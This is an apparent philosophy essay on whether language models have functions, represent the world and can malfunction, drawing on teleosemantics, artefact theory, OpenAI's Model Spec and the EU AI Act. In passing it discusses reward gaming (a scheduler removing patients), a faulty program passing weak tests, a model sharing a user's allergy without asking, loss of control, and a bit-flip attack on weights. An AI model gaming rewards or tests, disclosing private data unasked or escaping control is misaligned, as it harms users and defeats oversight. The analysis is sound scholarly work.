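Two household products illustrate the reasoning. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. After children started playing with it, the manufacturer began to sell it as a toy and improved it by adding colours and moulds, so now it is a toy. WD-40 began as a product for displacing water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant and rust remover, but the company does not seem to have changed the basic formula to suit those uses, so Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that it is still just a water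 displacer. They think language models are more like Play-Doh, because developers have altered them to suit their new uses.

The verdict on WD-40 is too strict for a selected-effect theory. If the company keeps making the old formula because customers like how it loosens bolts, then the fact that earlier cans loosened bolts helps explain why cans exist today. The same reasoning applies to a language model that a company keeps copying because it answers questions well. Further training strengthens the case, because the new use then helps explain the model's weights as well as the number of copies.

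Grzankowski and colleagues also compare a model trained to answer questions about baseball with one trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so that can't explain why only the baseball model can list the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s. But a defender of the "just prediction" view can answer that the two models learned to predict different text, which explains the difference without giving either model a function beyond prediction. The Play-Doh argument is harder to answer because it depends on what the later training rewarded.

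### Reference to the world

A model might have the function of answering questions and still have no states that represent anything outside language. In 1990 Stevan Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Every entry leads only to more unfamiliar symbols, never to the things they stand for. A language model that learns only from text seems to be in the same position.

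Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that a model can get out of the dictionary. The final version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), takes two conditions from teleosemantics. An internal state refers to something in the world when

1. it stands in appropriate causal-informational relations to that thing, and
2. a history of selection has given it the function of carrying this information.

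The condition about information is fairly easy to meet, because every effect carries some information about its causes. People write about fires partly because there are fires, so a network that learns from their writing carries some information about fires. The network gets this information indirectly, but most people also know about enriched uranium only from what others have said. In a later post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that language models depend *completely* on such intermediaries, and that this is a substantial difference from animals.

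The condition about selection is harder to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from any ultimate functions it performs by predicting tokens, just as a heart circulates blood by contracting. Whether a predicted token is correct depends only on language, but an ultimate function can concern the world, such as describing it accurately.

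Their main argument is based on preference tuning, in which developers train a model towards answers that people prefer. In their simplest example, judges compare pairs of answers and pick the one that contains more truth and fewer falsehoods. Direct preference optimisation then makes the preferred answers more probable and the rejected ones less probable, without using a separate reward model. Suppose an internal state carries information about which city is Australia's capital, which helps the model produce the answers that judges prefer. Training then preserves the state because it carries that information. The accuracy of those answers depends on Australia and not just on patterns in text, so the state has acquired a function that concerns the world. A model that sometimes hallucinates can still have states whose function is to track facts, just as a stuck fuel gauge still has the function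 of indicating fuel.

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is too marginal to determine whether language models mean anything, since it isn't what makes them impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having meaning are separate matters. Many simple organisms have meaningful internal states, and a complicated system might produce impressive outputs that mean nothing. This is a good reply, and the objection has also weakened because fine-tuning now contributes much more to what models can do.

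A more serious difficulty is that the argument treats training as selection. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein also describe training as a form of artificial selection that optimises a model's parameters, and they therefore think that teleosemantics is broadly compatible with representation in AI. They acknowledge one crucial difference from natural selection, since mutations are random while training adjusts the weights in the direction of lower loss.

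Gradient descent on a prediction loss has no offspring to select among. This probably matters more than its lack of randomness, since a breeder could induce one particular mutation on purpose and still select among the offspring. Preference tuning does select some answers over others, but this gives functions to the answers more clearly than to the internal states that produce them. To show that those states have functions, Coelho Mollo and Millière would need to rely on competition between circuits, or on Shea's account of learning with feedback.

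They argue more tentatively that pre-training alone can sometimes give a state a function that concerns the world. There are far more possible descriptions than situations, so a network can predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising descriptions of it. Their example is Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict moves in records of the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, but its internal activity came to mark each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When researchers changed the mark for a square from "yours" to "mine", the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board.

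Coelho Mollo and Millière expect pre-training to have this effect only in limited domains, because games have strict rules and ordinary text is messy. Even in Othello, it is unclear whether the network's internal states are about a board or about the text. The moves so far determine the position, so a state that tracks the position also tracks a fact about the list of moves. If the records contain no mistakes, a network can't track one without tracking the other. But suppose a scribe recorded one move wrongly. The later moves in the record would still have been played on the real board, so a network that inferred the actual move would predict them better than one that predicted from the record as written. With enough records like that, training would favour tracking the board itself.

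They also suggest that a model can acquire a function from its prompt. For example, a prompt might list colour words with the amounts of red, green and blue in each colour, and ask for the next set of numbers. The examples do set a standard that depends on colours and not only on words. However, the weights don't change, and the relevant activity lasts only as long as the model is working on that text. Because this activity has no history of its own, any function it has is more plausibly derived from a mechanism for picking up tasks, as the function of a chameleon's new colour is derived from the mechanism that changes its colour. The mechanism for picking up tasks would have to come from pre-training, so the suggestion about prompts depends on whether the argument about pre-training succeeds.

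### Correspondence and public words

Some philosophers would rather not rely on histories of selection. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) rejects this reliance in its title, where "etiological" functions are those that depend on history. One alternative is to look for a correspondence in structure. Suppose that a model's vectors for Canberra, Sydney and Perth are spaced roughly as the cities are. This is not enough for representation, since three pebbles could be spaced that way too. But if the model compares the distances between its vectors to determine whether Sydney or Perth is closer to Canberra, the correspondence helps explain why it succeeds.

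To use this approach, we need to know what counts as success. A model that deals only in text may have no task except to produce suitable text. In that case, it succeeds because its vectors match how people write about the cities, and their match with Australia matters only because people mostly write accurately. If the task is to get the distances right, the match with Australia explains the success directly. A theory based on correspondence therefore still needs an account of what task the model acquired from training or some later use.

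A model's words might mean something even if its internal states do not. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* explores this possibility using Millikan's theory, which covers public language as well as thought. On her theory, words form families of copies, as genes do. People keep using the word "Canberra" because earlier uses enabled speakers and hearers to talk about the city. A chatbot that learned the word from human writing produces further copies, and these plausibly have the same function as the rest of the family, whatever is going on inside the chatbot.

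*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) raises the concern that appeals to the history of words make reference look too thin, as if it were only a chain from the output through the training data to somebody's use of the word and then to the object. The concern is justified if we want to learn about the model. A photocopy of a false sentence keeps the sentence's meaning and is also false, but the photocopier is working properly. Similarly, Millikan's theory of words can explain how a chatbot's answer can be false, but it doesn't show that anything in the chatbot has failed.

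### Text and belief in place of the world

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also starts from teleosemantics but reaches a very different conclusion from Coelho Mollo and Millière's. It argues that the internal states of a pre-trained model represent co-occurrence statistics (facts about which words occur together), and that fine-tuning redirects those states towards the beliefs people express in text and in their ratings of the model's outputs. It also argues that understanding something about the world does not require states directed at the world, so it does not conclude that the models must be incompetent.

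This conclusion about pre-training is plausible because the prediction loss doesn't depend on whether the text is true. If Australia's government had moved to Sydney while everyone went on writing "Canberra", the training would have been exactly the same. The conclusion seems particularly natural for Word2Vec, a 2013 program that turns words into vectors by training on which words appear near one another. Umeå University's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* begins the project of applying teleosemantics to language models with Word2Vec, where no human ratings complicate the matter.

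But the loss alone does not determine what a state represents. Natural selection favours whatever leads to more offspring, yet the frog's signal is about something frogs had to respond to in order to have offspring. If a network predicts text better by keeping track of the world, its states might be about the world for the same reason. This is plausible where the world helps explain what people write next, as it does after a mistake in an Othello record, but not where nearly all writers share an error, because a network that kept track of the facts would make worse predictions there.

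*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) makes the more sweeping objection that people can freely alter the training text, the ratings and the prompts, so there is no principled guarantee that a model represents the world. That is true, but a selected-effect theory doesn't need a guarantee. On such a theory, what a model represents depends on the text and ratings that actually shaped it. Similarly, an experimenter who raised frogs entirely on pellets would not change what the signals of wild frogs mean. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, treats the whole language model as a model in the scientist's sense. He argues that it directly represents a class of appropriate text, which its makers construct, and not the world.

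Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that training involves selection but asks what the model is tested against. A frog whose detector misfires goes hungry, so its mistakes have consequences in the same world that its signals are about. A language model is tested only on its language. When raters reward accuracy, they compare the model's text with their own beliefs, and the model receives only a number. Cojocariu concludes that the model gets its connection to the world from the raters. He thinks that teleosemantics applies only if selection works through the organism's own contact with what its states are about. He argues that nobody had to state this condition before because every animal met it.

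The condition seems to exclude some clear cases of representation. A child may learn the world's capitals from a teacher who ticks right answers and crosses wrong ones. The child's success depends on what the teacher believes, and neither of them may ever have been to Australia, but what the child learns is still about Canberra. Cojocariu would reply that the child, unlike the model, already has first-hand experience of streets and towns, to which the new words can attach. On his view, organisms achieve grounding by encountering the world and caring about it. But then his objection rests on the model's lack of experience and would apply even if no raters were involved.

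Cojocariu's most vivid example is a group of settlers who take a language model to Mars. Their own language soon changes, because on Mars things weigh less and "outside" means a lethal vacuum, but the model still recommends stepping outside for some fresh air. Cojocariu takes this to show that the model's states vary with text about a world and not with the world itself. But if the settlers lost contact with Earth, their beliefs about it would also become outdated, and we would say that those beliefs were still about Earth and had become false. The model's advice on Mars shows that its states are out of date, and a state can be out of date only if it is about something.

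Other kinds of AI system could still meet Cojocariu's condition. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to recent models for controlling robots, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images and language with the robot's own positions and movements. They say that at least some of these models' internal states persist because they help the system choose actions that bring about a certain result in the world. They also suggest that the contents of a model's states may not match human concepts, because its training was so unlike a human life. A state could then track something that matters for earning reward but that people have no word for.

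### One state and three kinds of score

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) takes seriously the possibility that language models represent whether sentences are true, since tracking truth is useful in many contexts. Suppose a model has such a state, T, which is usually active when the model processes a true statement and makes the model more likely to assert that statement. Whether T is *for* tracking truth depends on how it helped at each stage of training.

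In pre-training, T could help only by improving the prediction of text. Suppose "The capital of Australia is" continues with "Canberra" 90% of the time in the training text and with "Sydney" the other 10%. A model that gives the two words those probabilities has an average loss of −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or about 0.33. A more truthful model that gives "Canberra" 0.99 and "Sydney" 0.01 has an average loss of about 0.47. Training will therefore lower the second model's probability for "Canberra" toward 0.9, which makes the model less truthful.

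A state that tracks truth can still be useful for prediction. Someone who lies about where he was last night will avoid naming the real place, so a network that has worked out where he was can rule out one answer. Pre-training could thus favour a state that tracks truth, combined with other states that track who is likely to say something false. But if nearly everyone believes a falsehood, the text may contain no sign that it is false, and T will do best by treating it as true. Pre-training therefore favours something closer to tracking what most informed writers accept.

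Preference tuning introduces a different standard, which is the raters' choices. Suppose raters see a hundred pairs of answers, each with one true answer and one false one. They always pick the answer they believe, and in ninety pairs that is the true one. A state that tracked truth perfectly would favour the chosen answer ninety times, while a state that tracked the raters' beliefs would favour it every time. Training therefore puts some pressure on T to match the raters' beliefs even when those beliefs are false.

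Even so, the ten mistakes do not prove that T is about the raters' beliefs, because a signal can mean something that is often absent. The ninety successes are harder to interpret. In each, the model's answer was true, so the rater believed it and the model earned approval, which plays the part that nourishment plays for the frog. If we follow Millikan, T is about what had to be the case for the model to earn approval, which is that the rater believed the statement, whether or not it was true. If we follow Neander, T is about what the system responded to as a means of earning approval, which may well be the truth of the statement, since the model had no direct access to what the rater believed. In the frog's case, Millikan's approach gave the more ambitious meaning, food, and Neander's the more modest one, but here Neander's approach is the one that leads to truth.

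Developers can also use automatic checks. Suppose the model writes a program that should return the larger of two numbers, and T is active when the model is about to state that the program is correct. The check runs the program on 3 and 5, then on 2 and 9. The larger number comes second both times, so a faulty program that always returns the second number passes, and training would reward T for being active just as it would for a correct program. If someone adds a test with 7 and 4, the faulty program fails, and training would then reward T for distinguishing it from a correct one.

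Somebody wrote the tests, but the score from a check like this depends on what happens when the computer runs the program, not on raters' beliefs about it. Cojocariu's complaint that the selection takes place entirely in language is therefore much weaker here. This is not true for capital cities, where an automatic check can only compare the model's answer with a list that a person wrote, and so depends on that person's beliefs. T may then have different histories for different subjects. Its function might be to track which programs pass the tests in the case of programming, and what raters and the writers of lists believe in the case of geography.

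### How later stages change earlier functions

Developers usually run these stages one after another, and a later stage can affect T's function in several ways, including by adding a new function without removing the old one. Preference tuning normally keeps the model fairly close to its earlier behaviour so that its answers stay fluent. If T still helps the model stay close to that behaviour, T can keep the function it got from predicting text while gaining another from the raters' approval.

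A later stage can also replace a function. Play-Doh is no longer for cleaning wallpaper, because nobody has made or improved it for that purpose in a long time. On the modern-history theory, T would lose its function in prediction if the later training were long enough and predicting text no longer helped to explain why T persisted. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* claims that fine-tuning *redirects* representation, which requires something like this replacement. If the old pressure continues alongside the new one, fine-tuning adds a function without replacing the old one. A later stage might also not involve T at all. Training on computer code might never use the part of the network that deals with capital cities, and it would then give that part no new function.

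Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine two models with exactly the same weights. One went through pre-training and preference tuning, while the other went through only pre-training and reached the same weights by an extraordinary coincidence. On their view, the second model has only the references that pre-training can provide, so states that depend on preference tuning for their reference in the first model refer to nothing in the second. If T got its connection with truth from the raters, then when both models make the same false statement, T could be in error in the first model but not in the second.

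No one will ever see this coincidence, but developers can vary one stage of training while holding the others fixed. They could keep the pre-trained model, correct the raters' ten mistakes and repeat the preference tuning, whereas biologists cannot rerun the frog's evolution with better food. If T is unchanged, the mistakes made no difference to it. If T's response changes only for the statements the raters had got wrong, that response had depended on their judgments. But the experiment would not settle what T represents in the ninety cases the raters got right, since their beliefs match the truth there in both runs.

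One could try to avoid these difficulties by defining a thing's meaning as whatever some process optimised it to reflect. A line on a map means a river because the mapmaker adjusted it until it fitted the river. This definition separates what a message means from what we can infer from it. If a guest mentions that the kitchen is closed, we may infer that he is hungry, but his words mean that the kitchen is closed because he chose them to fit that fact. The definition also covers gradient descent without requiring us to look for copies or rivals, since repeatedly adjusting weights to fit a target is a form of optimisation.

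T's meaning, however, depends on which process did the optimising. The preference-tuning program adjusted T to fit the raters' choices, including the mistaken ones. But the company may have hired those raters and told them to reward accuracy so that the model's answers would fit the facts. If the company's efforts count as part of the optimisation, T means that a statement is true, even when the raters were wrong about it. If only the program's adjustments count, T means that the raters would accept the statement.

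## What developers intend a model to do

OpenAI hires raters and writes automatic checks because it wants a certain kind of model, and it might have wanted the same kind even if it had trained the model very differently. On most theories of artefacts, what a thing is for depends a good deal on what its maker wants, but the theories disagree about how much. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) mentions two examples that help to tell the theories apart, a type of ballpoint pen that does not write at all and a telephone that somebody uses as a doorstop.

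### Pens that never wrote and telephones that hold doors

The simplest theory is that an artefact is for whatever its designer intended. A new type of pen is then for writing, even if no pen of that type has ever written. A telephone used to hold a door open is not a defective doorstop if the door swings shut, because its designer didn't intend it to hold doors. But the theory also lets designers give artefacts functions they could never perform. If an inventor intends a box of magnets to run forever without power, then that is its function, and every such box is malfunctioning.

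In *Technical Functions* (2010), Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas explain an artefact's function in terms of use plans. A use plan is a series of actions by which somebody hopes to reach a goal with the help of an artefact, such as uncapping a pen and drawing its tip across paper. Designers devise these plans and communicate them to users. Roughly, an artefact has a function relative to a plan if people are justified in believing that it can do something that helps the plan succeed, and the designers chose it for that reason. The box of magnets has no function, because nobody is justified in believing that it will run forever. The pen is a harder case, because it would apparently lose its function just when people discovered that it couldn't perform it. Good drawings might have justified the belief that it would write, but a thousand failures would remove that justification. The account handles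 the telephone better, since someone who works out how to prop a door with it, and tells others, has designed a small use plan.

Beth Preston's theory is closer to the selected-effect theory. For Preston, an artefact's proper function is whatever earlier copies did that led people to keep making them. Writing is therefore not the pen's proper function, whatever its designer hoped. (Preston uses the term "phantom function" for cases like amulets, which people keep making for a purpose that amulets can't serve.) Holding the door is at first only a causal role of the telephone, but it would become a proper function if a manufacturer began making telephones because they held doors.

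On Millikan's theory, the pen has a derived function of writing, just as a new kind of can opener has a derived function of opening cans even if it doesn't work. The telephone is a less clear case because the user's intention produced only its position by the door, not the telephone itself. Strictly, the function may therefore belong to the position.

Like the untried pen, a newly trained language model has a function immediately on the designer theory and Millikan's, and also on the use-plan theory if tests justify the company's confidence. On Preston's theory, it has no function until people copy it because of what it did. That may take only a few days for a popular model, but the function may not be the one its makers intended. If most customers keep paying for a model sold as a research assistant because it writes good wedding speeches, Preston's theory supports counting speechwriting,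 rather than research, as its function.

### Whether a program can malfunction

Even if we agree on what a program is for, it may be unable to malfunction in the way a pen can. Floridi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of malfunction. An artefact *dysfunctions* if it performs its function less reliably or effectively than one can justifiably expect of artefacts of its type. A starter motor with a few missing teeth usually starts the car but sometimes fails, and an old windscreen wiper leaves streaks. An artefact *misfunctions* if it does its job but also has an avoidable, unwanted side effect, like a camera that takes good pictures but gets hot enough to burn the photographer. Without the avoidability condition, every petrol car would misfunction by producing exhaust. They accept that we may come to see exhaust as a misfunction as clean cars become common.

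Their argument that software cannot dysfunction is roughly this:

1. A copy of a program dysfunctions only if it performs worse than other copies of the same program.
2. All the copies contain the same instructions, so on sound hardware they perform equally well.
3. So no copy dysfunctions.

Suppose a programmer means to multiply two numbers but writes *x* + *y*. Every copy of the program adds correctly. Floridi and colleagues say we should judge the copies by whether they add, since that is what the code instructs the computer to do, and hold the programmer responsible for the mistake.

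They treat side effects similarly. In 2008 a patch for the online game *EVE Online* used the same file name as the operating system's start-up instructions, and several thousand computers would not start. Every copy of the patch had this fault, so there was no normal copy to compare a faulty one with. Only the program as a type can misfunction, and only by comparison with some possible program that does the same work without the side effect. They doubt that even this is a genuine misfunction, because it always comes from a design error. They conclude that Millikan was wrong to hold that members of any functional category can be defective.

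The conclusion depends on which things we compare. Floridi and colleagues allow that if every camera of one model failed to take pictures, we could say that the model was dysfunctioning as a *camera*. By the same reasoning, the program that adds is dysfunctioning as a multiplication program, since other multiplication programs multiply. Floridi and colleagues make this wider comparison for side effects but not for failures because, they say, failures of a whole type reduce to design errors. But on their own account, the side effects also reduce to design errors.

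In *Can't Software Malfunction?*, De Haas and Houkes (2025) question a different step. They think the argument assumes that software is self-contained and that it determines what the machine will do, and they find neither assumption credible for modern software and computers. A program may work for years and then fail because somebody updated another program it relied on. De Haas and Houkes add that questions about what failed and who could have anticipated it generally have no single clear answer.

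### Weights that nobody wrote

The point about copies applies fairly well to language models. Two copies of a model may give different answers to the same question, but over many questions neither copy will be more accurate than the other. If one were, we would look for a damaged file or a faulty chip.

The point about design errors applies poorly to neural networks. Floridi and colleagues follow a program from its specification to an algorithm, then to code and hardware, and ask at which stage an error occurred. In the program that adds, a reader can find the plus sign that should have been a multiplication sign. People write the code that trains and runs a network, and that code may be free of mistakes. But nobody writes the weights, so they contain no place where someone wrote one thing and meant another.

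The error sometimes lies in the choice of data or training objective, as when a company hires careless raters. But Kalai and colleagues' proof about birthdays applies even if every sentence in the training text is true. If "design error" covers that case too, it refers only to the gap between what the developers wanted and what they got, not to a mistake that somebody made. De Haas and Houkes find that the argument about software presupposes "complete control", among other things. The developers of a language model don't have complete control, whether or not programmers do.

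It also makes little sense to judge a network by what its weights instruct the computer to do. We can judge the adding program by its instructions because addition is something a person might have wanted. A network's weights also define a mathematical function, but one that nobody could have wanted or even written down. If computing it were the network's purpose, "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" would be a correct answer, and so would everything else ChatGPT has written. Dewhurst (2014), in *Mechanistic miscomputation*, argues that a programmer's error cannot make a physically sound computing mechanism miscompute. That may be right about the computer, but it leaves us with no standard for judging the model unless we take one from outside the weights.

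Misfunction is easier to apply, because we can identify a side effect without knowing who wrote what. In one example from OpenAI's current Model Spec, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a user asks the model to order chicken pad thai. An old email available to the model mentions her severe peanut allergy. In one of the bad replies, the model places the order and tells the restaurant about the allergy without asking her. As a side effect of the order, the restaurant receives medical information she had not chosen to share. The model could have avoided this by asking first, as it does in the good reply. A type of model that regularly shared such information without asking would be misfunctioning by Floridi and colleagues' definition, even if it ordered the right food.

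### Meaning by design

If developers' intentions can provide a standard for judging what a model does, they may also give its words meaning. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, an essay on nonsite.org, argues that they do. It replies to the philosopher Steffen Koch, who relies on Saul Kripke's account of names. On that account, someone can refer to Einstein even if all she believes about him is that he invented the atomic bomb, which is false. She can do so because she learned the name through a chain of speakers that goes back to Einstein himself. Koch thinks that a language model joins such chains when it trains on human writing.

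The essay denies this because training uses the writing only as data about sequences of words. Someone can count how often "and" occurs in Kant's books without knowing what they are about, and does not acquire his opinions by counting.

The essay still argues that ChatGPT's sentences can be true or false, because its designers built it to answer questions with true sentences. Its author, Samuel, shares an email account with a son of the same name, and a bank writes to "Samuel" about buying a car. Nobody at the bank has either of them in mind, yet the message is about only one of them, because the bank and its customers set up the system so that names on forms would refer to the people who filled them in. Similarly, a thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" displays a truth, because its designers built it to. An accidental duplicate of ChatGPT, with no designers, would produce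 the same strings of words, but none of them would be true.

The argument against Koch is hasty. On Millikan's theory of public words, the word "Canberra" in a model's output is a copy of instances in its training text, even if the model learned only from sequences of words. The person counting "and"s is a poor comparison because she produces no new ones.

The positive argument faces a worse difficulty, because designers can intend a machine to produce true sentences only if those sentences can already be true or false. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" has its meaning in English before any model writes it. The designers' intention then explains why we may count a false sentence as a failure of the model, but the sentence's meaning seems to come from English. This is less of a problem for the thermostat, because its designers could have chosen a row of coloured lights and decided for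 themselves what each colour meant.

The thermostat's designers also connected the display to the temperature, by choosing a sensor whose state varies with the temperature and wiring it to the digits. Similarly, the bank's programmers put a space in the message for the customer's name. The developers of a language model chose an objective and data, but training produced whatever connects the model's answers to Australia. The essay describes the model's semantics as emerging from the program as a whole, which is close to this view.

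Not knowing how a model works matters less for assigning a function to the whole model than for assigning functions to its parts. A breeder who wants a dog that will herd sheep knows nothing about the dog's nerve cells, but herding is still what she bred the dog for. Likewise, a company can intend a model to answer truthfully without knowing how it will do so, and the model can have that function. But the breeder has no intentions about a particular nerve cell, and nobody at OpenAI intended a particular pattern of activity to mark familiar names. At most, such a pattern gets a function by contributing to what the developers wanted from the whole model. Two networks could meet the same intention with different parts, so the intention would not determine which parts ought to be there. Showing that a part has malfunctioned will usually require something other than the developers' intentions,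 such as a history of competition between circuits.

### What the Model Spec and the constitution record

Developers increasingly write down what they want their models to do. OpenAI released the first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024, and its *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) describes the document as specifying how the company wants its models to behave. The current version is dated 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, and reports that OpenAI calls the first the foundation of its approach.

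Faithfulness in this sense can require more than literal obedience. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes a user who wants help comparing job offers and has previously said she likes predictable hours. The model may consider this preference as long as it tells her and lets her correct it. In a passage that thezvi quotes, the Spec also warns that a model that "privately decides" what somebody really wants undermines that person's agency. So a model could fail either by doing exactly what a user typed or by doing what it predicted she would eventually want.

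This suggests an answer to what a general-purpose model is for. Infobae reports that OpenAI now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant" because people use it in so many ways and settings, too many for a complete list of tasks. But the roles in the Spec can apply in all of them. Users direct the model's work and developers direct the applications they build on it, both within boundaries that OpenAI sets. A general-purpose model could therefore have the function of matching what the people entitled to direct it want, much as the chameleon's pigment mechanism has the function of matching whatever the animal is sitting on. When a user asks what "PGGB" stands for, the model's function would be to tell her or to say that it can't. A chameleon sits on one thing at a time, though, while users, developers and OpenAI may want different things from a model at once. OpenAI's chain of command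 is supposed to settle those conflicts.

A standard set by a document can change while the model's weights stay the same. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that the company began releasing GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026 and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the Spec on 18 August. Suppose the model exaggerated its abilities in the same words on 17 and 19 August, and nothing in the older text had ruled this out. If the Spec *is* the standard, only the second exaggeration was a failure. It is more natural to say that OpenAI had never wanted its models to exaggerate and had now written this down. But then the Spec is only evidence of what the company wants, and it can be incomplete or late.

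OpenAI's Model Spec can also be ahead of its models, since the company aims to describe behaviour up to about three months in advance. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, according to the company, current models do not fully reflect the October version. We would not usually call an old telephone broken because it lacks a feature that new ones have, and a model that falls short of a Spec written after its training is a little like that telephone.

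When training teaches a model something contrary to the Spec, OpenAI may remove the mismatch by changing either the model or the Spec. Changing the Spec is legitimate, since the behaviour may turn out to be better than the rule. But a Spec revised to match a behaviour doesn't show that OpenAI intended that behaviour beforehand. To show that, we need a version of the Spec from before the behaviour appeared.

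It is also unclear whose intentions the Spec records. Dozens of people at OpenAI have contributed text to it, and the company changed some of it after surveying more than a thousand members of the public, as OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes. The Spec is still useful as evidence, because a group can intend something that no member privately has in mind, as the bank's email shows. But it is risky to read much into a single phrase, since it may have been the only wording that everyone would accept.

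A published intention can also differ from the one that guided the work. The Spec commits OpenAI to optimising answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or time spent on the site. It doesn't show whether some part of the training rewarded time on the site anyway. If it did, records of that training would be better evidence than the Spec of what the people in charge of it wanted. OpenAI also publishes tests of how well its models comply with the Spec, but these measure the models' behaviour rather than the company's intentions.

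Anthropic's equivalent document is a constitution for its model Claude. Thezvi contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the principles and rules of action in OpenAI's Spec. This difference affects what counts as a failure. One confident guess breaks a rule against stating guesses as facts. But a single bad answer from Claude is weaker evidence that it lacks the character Anthropic wanted, because an honest person can make a false statement without ceasing to be honest.

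A constitution can also be part of the training. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticised and rewrote its own answers using written principles. A model then judged which of two answers fitted a principle better, and training rewarded answers like the ones it chose. The text that expresses the developers' intent therefore helps to set the training objective. This brings what developers intend closer to what training rewards, but the two can still differ because the judging model can be wrong about which answer fits the principle better.

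### Intended purpose in law

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines the intended purpose of an AI system as the use for which its provider intends it, as specified in the instructions for use, the sales material and the technical documentation. These documents therefore help determine the purpose and are not just evidence of it. If a company advertises a chatbot for checking whether two medicines are safe together, that is its intended purpose, even if everyone at the company privately thinks of it as a toy. This is close to Houkes and Vermaas's view, on which designers have to communicate a use plan and not merely have one. The Act has a separate category, reasonably foreseeable misuse, for uses outside the intended purpose that a provider could expect from ordinary human behaviour.

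General-purpose models fit this scheme awkwardly. The Act defines them by their ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and it attaches intended purpose to systems, not to models. A firm that builds a tool for sorting hospital patients on top of a general model therefore decides what the tool is for. The model's developer must still list, in its technical documentation, the tasks that it intends the model to perform. If the list includes "answering questions", every wrong answer counts as a failure to perform an intended task. The same weights would have far fewer failures if the developer had instead written "drafting text for a person to check".

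The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Its list of definitions does not include "malfunctioning". The obvious reading is that a system malfunctions when it does not do what its intended purpose requires, since that is the kind of purpose the Act defines.

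The definition rarely forces anyone to decide what "malfunctioning" covers, because "incident" includes most of what that word might leave out. Suppose the tool for sorting patients sends home everyone below a certain risk score, as its documentation says it will, and one of them dies as a result. That could be a serious incident even though the tool did what its provider intended. If the tool instead ignores the score and sends home a patient who turns out to be well, it has malfunctioned by the standard of its documentation, but no serious incident has occurred.

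## Which errors count as malfunctions

Safety researchers use the word "malfunction" broadly. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* with the help of over a hundred other experts. According to IISD, the report divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. It counts two very different problems as malfunctions, unreliability and loss of control. According to Inside Privacy, unreliability covers fabricated information, flawed code and misleading medical advice. ASIS describes loss of control as at least one AI system operating beyond anyone's control.

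This is a sensible way to group risks, because in both cases harm can occur without anyone intending it. But the grouping doesn't show whether anything in the system has failed. An uncontrollable system might be doing exactly what its training favoured, and doing it extremely well.

### Three standards

An error can be a failure by the training objective, a failure of some part of the network to do what selection favoured it for, or a failure to do what the developers intended. The second standard applies only if the part has a selected-effect function. Nearly every error that people complain about is a failure by developer intent, so using that standard alone would count almost all of them as malfunctions.

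An item that fails to perform its function may have nothing wrong with it, like the healthy heart in a dish of salt water. So far "malfunction" has covered such failures too, but for sorting errors it helps to say that an item malfunctions only if it would also fail in its Normal conditions. The heart in the dish then doesn't malfunction, because it is outside its Normal conditions and would work in them. Part of a network is in its Normal conditions when circumstances are like those in which its past successes led training to keep it. We can test the part by restoring those circumstances and seeing whether it works.

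Some unwanted behaviour is not a failure by the standard of the training objective. Suppose a hospital rewards a scheduling program for short waiting lists, and the program shortens them by removing patients. The program did what it was rewarded for, and the hospital's mistake was choosing that reward.

These cases are worth separating because they need different repairs. Restoring from a backup can fix a damaged file, but it will not help the hospital, because its program would do the same thing even from a perfect copy.

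### Corrupted weights

Damage to a trained model's weights is the clearest candidate for malfunction. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) searched for the most damaging bits to reverse in a network that classifies photographs. Reversing 13 of the 93 million bits that stored the network reduced its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%. Reversing a hundred bits at random lowered accuracy by less than 1%.

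The damaged network fails by all three standards. Its loss is far higher than it was at the end of training, any parts with selected-effect functions can no longer perform them, and nobody wanted a network that is wrong 999 times in a thousand. It fails even on ordinary photographs, so unusual conditions don't explain the errors.

Less severe damage can be harder to judge. If a disk error alters a weight that never did anything useful, the network loses no ability it was supposed to have. But if the error stops a part from supplying guesses when that was its function, the part is malfunctioning, even though the developers may be glad that the model no longer invents meanings for acronyms. A tapeworm with defective hooks is likewise malfunctioning, even if the defect benefits its host.

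Fine-tuning also changes weights and can make a model worse at things it used to do well. We don't call this corruption, because fine-tuning is a further stage of the history that the model's functions depend on. A disk error, by contrast, changes the weights regardless of what they do. The model keeps the same functions but loses the ability to perform them.

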